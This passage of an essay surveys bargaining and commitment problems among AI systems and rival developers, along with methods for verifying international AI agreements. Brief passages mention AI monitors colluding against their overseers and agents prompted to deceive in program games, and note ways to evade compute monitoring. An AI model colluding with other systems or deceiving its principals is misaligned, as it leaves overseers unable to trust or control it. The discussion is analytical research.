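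These agents were simple programs that knew each other's payoffs exactly and could not talk. Language models can talk, and this helps a great deal. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) ran 720 games in which two models shared a pool of resources, exchanged up to five messages each, and then bought from the pool at the same time. If they tried to buy more than it held, the round failed and both got nothing. When the models' interests clashed most, about four in five rounds failed without conversation. With conversation, 24.7 percent still failed, compared with 6.9 percent when their interests were compatible, even though each model could find the best joint plan when it worked alone with full information.

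Pairs of different models often did better than two copies of the same one, though the 2021 experiment might suggest the opposite. Under high conflict, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 mini failed in 10.6 percent of their rounds together, while Sonnet failed in 30 percent with a copy of itself and GPT-5 mini in 22.7 percent. So separate development doesn't have to make bargaining harder. But these models weren't committed to conflicting rules. Some failures also occurred because the models lost track of earlier commitments, which stronger models may do less often.

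Today's models may also reach agreement because they concede easily. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models accepted most of the offers they received, whereas agents programmed to maximise their own gains often refused. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) found that model buyers and sellers agreed readily, but seldom on terms that were both efficient and equitable. A firm or state with a lot at stake would probably train its negotiator not to concede so easily, and negotiations might then fail more often.

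Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, came closer to testing conflicting values by having two agents negotiate over scarce hospital resources. The final allocation could satisfy standards of fairness that neither agent would have met alone. But only one agent followed a stated ethical theory, while the other had none or was prompted to favour certain demographic groups. In a stronger test, the principals of two capable models would each choose a different fair rule to their own advantage, and researchers would measure how often talks fail and how often the more stubborn side wins.

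### Threats and the disagreement point

The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all measure gains from the disagreement point, so a party can improve its share by changing what happens if talks fail. When the parties are dividing 100 in money, all three rules give A

$$\frac{100 + d_A - d_B}{2}.$$

With disagreement payoffs of 50 and 30, A gets 60. Now suppose A prepares a cyberattack that it will launch if there is no deal, which would lower A's payoff by 10 and B's by 30. The disagreement payoffs become 40 and 0, and A's share rises to 70. A gains 10 by threatening an attack that would leave it worse off if launched. B can prepare threats too. Only the difference between the two disagreement payoffs affects the split, so the contest over threats is zero-sum, even though both sides want a deal.

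Nash (1950) left threats out of his theory by assuming that neither party could affect the other without its consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extends the theory to situations in which threats can affect the outcome. *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* considers larger groups, in which every set of players chooses a joint threat before a settlement rule determines the outcome.

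Whether a fair rule should count such gains depends partly on what the rule is for. Nash meant his rule to describe what rational bargainers would do, and a description that ignored effective threats would be wrong. A settlement must also give each side at least what it could get by carrying out its threat, or that side will refuse. But Kıbrıs notes that one can also read a bargaining rule as a recommendation, like one an arbitrator might make. A recommended rule that rewards threats gives everyone a reason to build them. Building them uses up part of what the parties could have shared, and a threat that someone misjudges may have to be carried out. The utilitarian rule avoids rewarding threats by ignoring the disagreement point, but it can then recommend a deal that leaves one side worse off than no deal.

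A possible compromise is to calculate the split as if nobody had prepared any special threats, and adjust it only if a party could do better by carrying out its threat. In the cyberattack example, both parties do better with the original split of 60 and 40 than with the 40 and 0 they would get if A attacked, so A gains nothing by preparing the attack. The parties would still have to agree on what counts as a threat. For example, a country that would stop exporting chips if talks failed might see this as ordinary trade policy, and its rival might disagree and consider it extortion.

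### Computing power, control and compensation

DiGiovanni's examples of what AI systems might bargain over include shares of computing power and the written specification for a jointly trained successor. Computing power is easy to divide, but only its users know what it is worth to them. In the cluster example, the Nash rule gives B one third. B would get half if it could successfully pretend that its value for the cluster, like A's, was proportional to its share. Kıbrıs reports that under the Nash rule each side does best by understating how quickly extra units lose value to it, and that when both do this over a single good they end up with equal shares. Under the utilitarian rule B would want to exaggerate how much the cluster matters to it, and under the egalitarian rule to understate it. Dividing the hours equally removes these incentives to misreport. In the example this gives a total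 payoff of 1.21, only slightly below the 1.25 under the utilitarian rule, but the loss could be much larger if one side had hardly any use for its half.

Control over a jointly built AI system is harder to divide, because 51 percent of the votes may give one party all of the control. Torges thinks a joint system would be better than several compatible ones, because if every developer joined, no AI systems would need to bargain with each other. The developers would still have to agree on how the system weighs their goals or what share of it each owns. They might do better to bargain over many clauses at once. In Nash's example, two people barter with nine small goods, and each gives up some goods for others they value more. One gains 12 and the other 5, each measured on their own scale of value. Firms writing a specification could trade in the same way. For example, one could decide the clauses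 on military use and the other those on commercial access.

Compensating a leader for slowing down raises the question of threats again. Suppose a leading firm expects 60 from racing ahead and its rival expects 10, while a slower pace would be worth 100 to them together. Splitting the extra 30 equally would give the leader 75 and the rival 25. But suppose the rival expects only 10 because the leader's haste exposes it to accidents, and would otherwise expect 30. If the leader can't claim credit for ending a danger it created, the starting point is 60 and 30, and splitting the remaining 10 equally gives the leader 65 and the rival 35. Both firms prefer either split to racing, but they can still fail to agree because each considers a different starting point fair. The first method also gives a leader a reason to look reckless before the talks begin. Between companies, a payment for slowing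 down would probably attract the same antitrust objections as the September 2026 proposals did.

### Ways to settle on a rule

Parties may find it easier to agree on a rule before they know whom it will favour. If two firms each have an even chance of being A or B in the cluster example, each firm's expected payoff is 0.625 under the utilitarian rule, 0.622 under Nash, 0.618 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 0.604 under equal shares. Both firms then rank the rules in the same order, and the differences between the rules are tiny compared with the loss from failing to agree, which leaves both with zero. Torges similarly argues that developers should settle these questions early, while they are still unsure how each arrangement would affect them. Negotiators who don't know exactly which deals are best also have more reason to look for a workable one than to refuse to compromise.

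This agreement on the best rule is fragile. A firm that thinks it has more than about a 55 percent chance of being B prefers equal shares to the utilitarian rule, although it would still lose far more from a breakdown than from accepting either rule. Once the roles are known, the disadvantaged firm will want to reopen the question unless something binds it to the agreed rule.

A mediator could propose a single split, so the parties wouldn't have to choose between their own proposals. But the mediator also needs a rule for dividing the gains, and parties that can predict each candidate's rule will argue over who should mediate. They also have the same reasons to misreport what they want as they would without a mediator.

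A formal procedure for choosing a rule runs into a similar difficulty. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986) studies a procedure in which each side names a rule. If the rules conflict, the procedure removes every option that gives either side more than its own rule just gave it, then applies both rules again to the options that remain. Suppose A names Nash and B names Kalai–Smorodinsky for the cluster. A's rule keeps giving A 0.667, because removing other options doesn't affect it. B's rule gives A 0.618 at first, then 0.644, then 0.656, and eventually 0.667. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both sides to name Nash. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) found that the procedure can produce inefficient outcomes and proposed a modified version. Other procedures favour other rules, so a party that prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky split has reason to reject van Damme's,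 and the two sides then disagree about the procedure instead of the rule. Torges expects this to happen to AI systems as well, because any method for choosing a rule will favour one of them.

Sometimes people settle such questions without argument because one answer stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called this a *focal point*, and an equal split is the most familiar example. But a split can be equal in different ways. In the cluster example, equal hours give A 0.5 and equal payoffs give it 0.618. People also differ in what seems natural. Torges cites experiments in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, with rejection leaving both with nothing. Average offers at Western universities usually ranged from 42 to 48 percent, but across fifteen small-scale societies they ranged from 25 to 57 percent.

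*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more than 20 language models could converge on the same answer without communicating. They often matched or beat people, but did badly when the obvious choice depended on culture or on common sense about numbers. More reasoning did not help, and sometimes a model picked the first option on a shuffled list after an elaborate argument. Models from the same family coordinated better, so rivals might benefit from using the same negotiator, but identical models can fail when the two sides need to play different roles. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), some models did badly in a version of the concert game when paired with themselves, because both made the same choice and neither gave way.

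Developers could also test their systems against one another before release and correct any that clash. Torges warns that if every new system must be compatible with those already in use, developers may race to release first and set the terms.

Each side could build an agent that accepts several rules for dividing the gains, rather than agreeing on one rule in advance. Stastny and colleagues gave their agents lists of acceptable rules. An agent that met an opponent following a different rule picked again from its own list, and punished only what it judged to be real cheating. In the coin game, the agent that maximised the total payoff scored 0.12 against an opponent that insisted on penalising inequality, and 0.69 against one that would accept either rule. In the concert game, agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no rule in common.

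Flexibility puts an agent at a disadvantage when it meets a stubborn one. If A accepts either the Nash split or equal shares and B accepts only equal shares, they settle on equal shares and A gets 0.5. That is better for A than nothing, but B has no reason to accept the Nash split as well. Each side therefore does best if it is the first to convince the other that its list of acceptable splits is short and final.

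## Making promises binding without a race to commit first

The first party to make its demand final can get a better deal, even if the demand is unreasonable. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that negotiators can gain by giving up options, because a party that cannot back down leaves the other to choose between giving way and having no deal. In the dispute over a prize worth 100, fighting is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, and sharing the savings equally gives them 60 and 40. Suppose A first makes itself unable to accept less than 69. B then accepts 31, because fighting is worth only 30 to it. If B commits first to a demand for 49, A accepts 51.

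If both bind themselves, their demands add up to 118 and they fight. A *commitment race* is a contest in which each party hurries to bind itself first so that the other must give way. The risk of a fight does little to discourage this. By binding itself, A gains 9 if B is still free to give way and loses only 1 if B is already bound, because A gets 50 from fighting and would have had 51 by yielding. A should therefore bind itself unless it thinks B is more than 90 percent likely to have done so, and the same goes for B. If neither can see what the other has done, in one equilibrium each binds itself with probability 0.9. They then fight 81 percent of the time and average 51.9 and 31.9, only slightly more than they would get from certain war.

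With AI, such commitments could be quicker to make and harder to break. In its research agenda on preventing these conflicts, the Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource. If verification takes time, both may lock in the demand before either learns what the other has done. An escape clause that drops a system's demand if the other has made an incompatible one might not help, because a rival that knows about it can exploit it by demanding more. Each system therefore has a reason to leave the clause out. Even two systems bound to fair rules could clash in this way if the rules differed.

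### Alice and Bob before they bargain

DiGiovanni's model, in which one side demands 50 percent and the other 70, shows how such mistakes can arise before bargaining starts. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, each choose a bargaining procedure, called a program. Each program uses information about the other program and the situation to determine what its agent will demand and how that agent will act if the talks fail, such as by leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. The model divides events at a time T, the first moment when each agent knows which single program the other has committed to.

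At any moment before T, an agent can do one of three things. It can commit by limiting the programs it will use in a way the other agent can verify. The limit may be partial, such as never accepting less than half, or indirect, such as handing the remaining decisions to a successor with particular values. It can open or close a channel of information about the other agent's commitments, such as a server that both trust. Or it can prepare by thinking longer or developing better ways to make and check commitments.

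Alice might prefer not to learn what Bob has done. Suppose she wants to use a sophisticated program but cannot yet prove to Bob that she is committed to it. Bob could commit to a high demand in the meantime, expecting her to see it and adapt. If Alice closes the channel through which she would learn of his demand, and shows Bob that she has, he can no longer influence her this way. But Bob may close his channel for the same reason, and the two could then commit to incompatible programs without knowing it.

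After T, the agents report their demands and fallback plans. If the demands are compatible, they divide the resource accordingly. If not, each carries out its fallback. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if they disagree. If Bob's program yields under pressure, he gets nothing. If it insists on half, he gets half, and if it is locked into demanding 70 percent, they fight. Bob therefore has good reason to choose a program that provably never yields, but if Alice has done the same, they may fight.

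DiGiovanni does not assume that the two choices form an equilibrium, because Alice and Bob must choose while unsure of each other and may guess wrong. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give an example with two AI assistants scheduling a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth the reverse, slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and no meeting is worth nothing. Each assistant expects the other to demand its own favourite slot but to yield to a program that always insists, so its best reply is to always insist. Both assistants do this, and the principals never meet.

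The model has only two agents, no private information, and commitments that are always fully credible. DiGiovanni doubts that private information or weaker commitments would change which remedies look most promising. That is a large assumption, because in Fearon's work private information is one of the main reasons bargaining fails.

### Programs that read each other

Programs can also make cooperation possible where ordinary promises would fail. In a *program game*, each party submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing an action. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such games in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Suppose the two firms with automated chief executives have only standard A on offer, which puts them in a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm submits a program that keeps the checks if the other firm's program is identical and drops them otherwise. If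 one firm switches to any other program, its rival drops the checks, and the firm that switched gets at most 1, less than the 4 or 3 it would get by cooperating. The firms can therefore cooperate even if they play only once.

This program is fragile because it compares text. An extra space or a renamed variable makes two programs count as different, so firms that wrote their own versions with the same intention would both drop the checks. They would have to agree on the exact code beforehand.

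Mihály Bárász and colleagues (2014) studied programs that reason about what another program will do, as did *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022). One of these programs, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. No other program can exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

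Two copies of DUPOC cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb: if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. If the statement "both programs cooperate" had a short enough proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both programs cooperate, and the programs find that proof. They don't need identical code, because the proof is about how they behave.

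A program can also simulate its opponent and copy the result. As in DiGiovanni and Clifton's scheme, a small probability $\varepsilon$ of cooperating unconditionally keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that ensuring the simulations end is harder with three players. Each simulation then starts $2-2\varepsilon$ new ones on average, so their number tends to grow without limit if $\varepsilon$ is below one half.

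Intuition is a poor guide to these games. Critch, Dennis and Russell found that some programs unexpectedly cooperate and others unexpectedly defect, even though each program can see exactly how the other works. They also listed ten open problems. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues settled the open question of what happens when DUPOC meets a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. They checked their results in the proof language Lean.

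Program games help players keep an agreement much more than they help them choose one. DiGiovanni and Clifton showed that a great many outcomes can be equilibria. Two firms that disagree over standards A and B can therefore write programs that enforce either one, but the mathematics gives them no reason to prefer the same one.

### What language models do with each other's code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could understand such programs and write their own. They first showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84.2 percent when they also scrambled every other name in the code.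 Strategies that used randomness were harder to predict. Newer models would probably do better, but an error rate of one in eight would be far too high for a treaty.

Next, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play one another. Each agent saw its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost only moderately to those that tried to exploit them. The researchers then calculated which type would spread if successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperators and a population of deceivers were both stable. In a version of the coin game, the agents told only to maximise their score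 took over.

These results are weak evidence that reading code produces cooperation. Each program played ten rounds, so an agent could cooperate by copying the opponent's last move. In the prisoner's dilemma the agents increasingly did this, and their programs used the opponent's code less after the first match. A single round would be a better test, because only the code could then give the models a reason to trust each other.

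Real rivals would also see less than each other's full code. They might be able to question a system without seeing its internal workings, or know only which family of models it belongs to. In experiments with simple programs, Duclaux and colleagues found that with more transparency, equilibria could sustain more cooperation, and more cooperation emerged as successful programs spread. They see this as partly a danger, because AI systems that monitor one another on people's behalf could use the same transparency to collude against their overseers.

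### Making a clash less costly

Programs may still lock in incompatible demands, so another approach is to limit the damage when they do. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how delegates settle a dispute that leaves every principal at least as well off, whatever the delegates would otherwise have done. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. It is attractive because the principals don't have to agree on what is fair or who would have won.

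*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can dare or swerve.

| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, Player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
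| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Under the agreement, each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and both are bound to follow a fixed rule for acting on the result. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance of a real crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve, which is worth −2 to each on average. The other improvements come from a full concession by Player 2, which is worth 8 to Player 1 and nothing to Player 2, and which Player 2 would never choose without the agreement. If Player 1 writes "dare" and Player 2 writes "swerve", Player 2 concedes and Player 1 gives back 3.

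Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Because every payoff changes in the same way, the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. If neither can predict the other, each dares one time in six in equilibrium in both games. The average payoff rises from 2.67 in the old game to 3.83 in the new one.

The proportions matter because making a clash less damaging can lead players to demand more. If the agreement raised the payoff from a crash to −2 and changed nothing else, each player would dare two times in five in the corresponding equilibrium. The chance of a crash would rise from about 3 percent to 16 percent, and each player's average payoff would fall from 2.67 to 2.2.

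Some versions of Chicken have no spare option like the full concession. For a version in which every outcome except a crash has a total payoff of 6, Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose insurance in reverse. The players bind themselves never to crash, but if both write "dare", they pay an outside investor 24, which leaves each with the same −9 as a crash. An investor who expects each of them to dare one time in six would pay up to 0.67 for this contract, and the players share the price. Daring is as risky for the players as before, but the investor now receives what a crash would have destroyed. The contract works only if the investor cannot influence the players and the players do not learn the price until they have finished playing.

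The players may still disagree over which improvement to adopt. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on random games, allowing payments made improvements more common but tended to make choosing among them harder, because the players could use payments to shift gains from one to the other.

### Surrogate goals

One side can make a similar change by giving its AI agent a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that draws threats away from what that side cares about. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a firm unless the firm leaves a market. The firm has told its agent to try as hard to prevent the rival from burning $100 as to prevent the advertisements. The rival can now threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out this threat, the firm loses nothing. The firm could also make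 its agent slightly less willing to give in to the threat of advertisements, to give the rival a reason to switch.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equivalent threat to burn money, and measured whether a model gave in to both equally often. Instructing the model to adopt the goal worked badly. Further training of GPT-3.5 worked much better, and so did a three-step procedure. The model first decides whether the message contains a threat to burn money, then translates it into the ordinary threat, and finally answers the translation without seeing the original. The original is hidden because a model that knows the threat is harmless to its user might be less inclined to give in.

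The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percent, compared with about 9 percent for the trained models. The models were old and could only give in or refuse. Real targets have other responses, such as running advertisements of their own, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The experiment also didn't test whether a threatener would believe the surrogate goal was real, and without that belief it has no reason to change its threat.

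### Keeping demands from rising

Even a well-designed agreement can fail if a party raises its demands beforehand because it expects the agreement to make a clash less damaging. The Center on Long-Term Risk is considering two conditions that might reassure the other side. Under *participation independence*, a party demands the same as it would have if the other had refused to take part. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it demands the same as it would have if it had known in advance that the other would refuse. An AI system that demands 60 percent whether or not its rival takes part meets the first condition. It fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 percent had it known its rival would refuse, because it has already raised its demand in expectation of a less damaging clash. The Center has not settled which condition is necessary.

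Programs that renegotiate can meet the condition of participation independence. Suppose one AI system demands half the control over a successor's values, while another demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each system's renegotiation program keeps that system's original demand. When the demands clash, as these do, both programs propose that the systems struggle for control without the device, and the proposal takes effect because both made it. Against an opponent that doesn't renegotiate, each program does what it would have done without renegotiation.

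DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that each side will be at least as willing to use some program of this kind as its original one, provided that side is certain the others won't punish it for being open to renegotiation. To avoid a new dispute over the fallback, each program can specify a set of outcomes it would accept. Under further assumptions, this guarantees each side at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling game, each principal would get at least 1, whereas two stubborn assistants would have left both with nothing.

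But a side that gives way in the scheduling game also gets only 1, so this guarantee means it loses nothing by holding out for 3. The Center acknowledges that the published program invites exploitation by offering its fallback too freely. It thinks the program should make the offer only if the other side doesn't bargain harder, but it has not yet formally confirmed that this works. The proof also requires that the parties commit independently and can check how each other's programs would have responded to different programs.

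Surrogate goals may need less checking, since a rival might only have to verify that the agent has the goal. However, they arguably have to come before any other bargaining commitments, because an agent that doesn't yet care about burnt money has nothing to lose when it sets its demands. A seemingly sensible safety rule could also get in the way. If developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, it could not adopt a surrogate goal during a war that had left no one available to approve the change.

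### How a leading state could show restraint

The hardest promise for states to make binding is the one a rising power would need to give its rivals before it becomes strong enough to ignore them. Patell and Guest (*Demonstrating Restraint*, 2026) consider how the United States could show that it would not use advanced AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it gained a decisive advantage. They argue that showing this would serve American interests, because a rival that expected such a threat might attack first.

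Spending money on gestures up front would not prove much about a government's intentions, because an aggressive government would pay for the same gestures as a restrained one. Both would want to avoid a preventive war, and the aggressive one has more to gain from reaching its advantage unharmed. A penalty for breaking the promise is more useful, but in Patell and Guest's basic model, a penalty stops an aggressive government only if it is at least as large as the gain from domination. That gain could be enormous, and a state that no longer needed other countries might care little about damage to its reputation. Intentions can also change as new leaders take office or existing leaders get used to power.

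For the near future, Patell and Guest suggest combining modest measures. The government could use diplomacy to explain its aims, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more control over first strikes, covert action and secret weapons programmes. It could also have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how they want their AI systems to behave. The details would matter. For example, one past bill on war powers might not have covered a fast strike with AI-designed weapons, because it applied only to combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

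More speculative measures would put something valuable at risk. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. It could also build weapons that work only after an enemy attack, or systems that automatically disable important American assets after an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar automatic penalty, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

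A state with advanced AI might be able to evade all of these. It could take back the chips by force, feed the weapons false information about whether an attack had occurred, or build new systems without the restrictions. A loss that would be huge today might also be trivial to a much richer country. Patell and Guest therefore think it would be very hard to make a credible promise if rivals are certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it against them. Rivals will probably be less certain, and may expect any advantage to be temporary. In that case, even partial reassurance could be enough to prevent an attack, and it would only have to last until they caught up.

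Patell and Guest also warn that tools for making binding commitments could help adversaries coerce the United States into particular commitments. They cite Schelling's remark that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself", but that power can also make a country more vulnerable. A government that cannot bind itself has an excuse for refusing to give up its future choices, since nobody could rely on its promise. Once it can bind itself, a rival has more to gain by threatening it. Patell and Guest suggest concentrating on tools suited to reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty. This may be hard with general-purpose tools, because hardware that can bind a state to restraint might also bind it to carry out a threat.

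### Which commitments are possible now

Governments can already make public pledges, change their laws on the use of force and appoint cautious officials. They can also make a law depend on what another country enacts. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that countries negotiating over the climate could write bills that take effect only if others pass suitable bills. Firms can sign ordinary contracts where courts will enforce them, or use smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that make payments when certain conditions hold. A smart contract can bind a party to pay, but it can't by itself stop a laboratory from training a model in secret.

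Placing chips abroad would not require a scientific breakthrough, but Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such a drastic step at present. Hardware that enforces limits on what an AI system can do may still take several years to develop, according to a 2025 estimate they cite. Program games work today for short pieces of code, but not yet for the large neural networks that firms and states would rely on, because nobody can prove how such a network will behave in every negotiation.

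Developers can write sovereignty or a surrogate goal into an AI system's instructions now, and train it to comply. This gives outsiders some evidence of what the developers intend, but the training sometimes fails, and users often find ways around it. To rely on the commitment, a rival would also have to know that the developer had not retrained the system since the last inspection, and anyone with a model's weights can remove such training cheaply.

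## Checking that the other side complies

A developer can retrain an AI system after promising how it will behave, so an agreement between rivals would need inspectors of some sort. They might have to check how much computing power a country has, what it uses that power for, whether its models passed agreed safety tests, and how the models behave once people are using them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that rules on all of these mostly need the same groundwork. Inspectors have to find out which models, data and code ran on a country's chips, and can then apply whatever test the rule calls for. They must confirm that the work a country declares happened as described and obeyed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large jobs, and that no large data centres are missing from the list. A cheat needs to get past only one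 of these checks. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95 percent of the time but a hidden data centre only 30 percent of the time, a cheat will hide a data centre, and the inspectors' chance of catching the cheat is 30 percent.

### Why inspectors would count chips

Algorithms and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) take up almost no space, so a country can easily hide them. Electricity use is harder to hide, but factories, hospitals and homes also use electricity, so inspectors would have to account for their use too. AI chips have fewer other uses, and training a leading model takes thousands of them for months. They are also very hard to make in secret. As Koopmanschap and Barten note in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), one company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. TSMC fabricates nearly all of those chips, and only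 three firms make the fast memory they use.

This approach misses small activities. Baker and colleagues aim to cover only work that uses thousands of chips over several months, and they concede that a powerful model may not need to run on that scale to be dangerous. The computation that went into a model is also only a rough guide to the harm it could do.

### How soon the methods could be ready

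*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long various verification methods would take to develop. It assumes strong political support for an agreement, but also that a cheating government might spend billions of dollars evading it.

| Method | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
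| Satellite images | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors who count chips on site | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint control of what enters and leaves a data centre | High | Under 2 years |
| Locating chips by timed signals | High | 2–4 years |
| Caps on data traffic between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Comparing power use with recorded patterns | High | Under 2 years |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
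| Secure devices that monitor or restrict chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

The methods that could be ready soonest tend to need the most cooperation from the inspected country. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that access can often replace technology. For example, inspectors who are allowed to read all the code running in a data centre don't need a device to infer what the data centre is doing.

### Declarations and the search for hidden chips

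The least intrusive step is for each country to declare its AI data centres and report every sale or transfer of chips. A country can cheat by leaving something out, and the declaration alone won't reveal the omission, but it gives inspectors a claim to check.

Public information already limits how many chips a country could hide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would limit a hidden cluster to roughly a million chips, which is still far more than a cheat would need for a large training run.

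New chips are easier to track, because inspectors can start at the factory and check each handover until the chips reach a data centre. A chip could also report its own location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each answer shows roughly how far away the chip is. The chip proves its identity with a secret key, so anyone who extracts the key can make another machine answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart suspect that a capable government could extract the keys from existing chips.

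Satellites can help find the old chips if they are in large data centres. They can reliably spot centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because centres of that size need unusually large cooling equipment. The researcher Joshua Clymer built software to recognise data centres in satellite images, and it found all those above 10 megawatts in its test set but none of the smaller ones. Smaller sites are harder to spot because a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

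Deliberate concealment makes the search even harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Their figure for what satellites can see comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Even so, some people want inspectors to find much smaller sites than they can. One draft treaty from 2025 would require monitoring of any cluster as powerful as 16 H100s.

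### Inspectors inside the data centre

At declared sites, inspectors can check serial numbers against the register, install cameras and watch the exits to make sure no chips leave. Nuclear treaties set precedents for this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Cameras could fill some of the gaps between visits. The inspection rules would also become outdated quickly. AMC Insights (2026) points out that the chemical-weapons protocols of 1997 still largely work because the weapons have changed little, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

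Counting chips shows where they are but not what they are used for. The simplest way to be sure a chip is not training a forbidden model is to cut its power, which inspectors can easily verify. This could help in an emergency, but shutting down a country's data centres would also stop all the work the agreement allows.

### Power, traffic and re-running the work

Sensors outside the chips could indicate what kind of work the chips are doing without exposing any code. Training a model tends to draw power in a different pattern from answering users' questions, which engineers call *inference*. But Scher and Thiergart estimate that a cheat could disguise training by making it perhaps 20 percent slower, a delay that a government could accept. Inspectors could counter this by reading the code once while recording the power use of approved work. They would then need to read the code again only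 if the pattern changed. But developers change their software often, so inspectors might have to return many times.

Data traffic gives a clearer signal. Copies of a model that are training together must exchange corrections after every step, while copies that answer questions can work separately. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, work through the numbers for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The corrections take up about 1.34 terabytes. If a group of chips sends and receives that much every ten seconds, its traffic in bytes per second is

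$$\frac{2 \times 1.34 \times 10^{12}}{10} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{11}.$$

A group of 72 chips doing inference might process 10,000 tokens (fragments of words) per chip each second. At two bytes per token, that is about 1.4 million bytes a second, less than a hundred-thousandth of the rate for training. A cap between those two rates would not slow inference but would make large training runs impractically slow.

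Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried this on two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Traffic between the machines averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second during training. It stayed below 1 megabyte a second while models generated text, images or video, although image generation reached 0.7 megabytes a second. They then trained a model with DiLoCo, a method that lets each machine work alone for hundreds of steps before the machines compare results. This cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, which would still take about 28 hours to send under a cap of 1 megabyte a second.

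The result is encouraging, but the test was small and easier than a real inspection. The monitoring software ran on the machines under inspection, so a real cheat might have tampered with it. Loading a model also broke the limit, so the rules would need an exception. The larger worry is that DiLoCo removed about 99 percent of the traffic, and newer methods may remove more.

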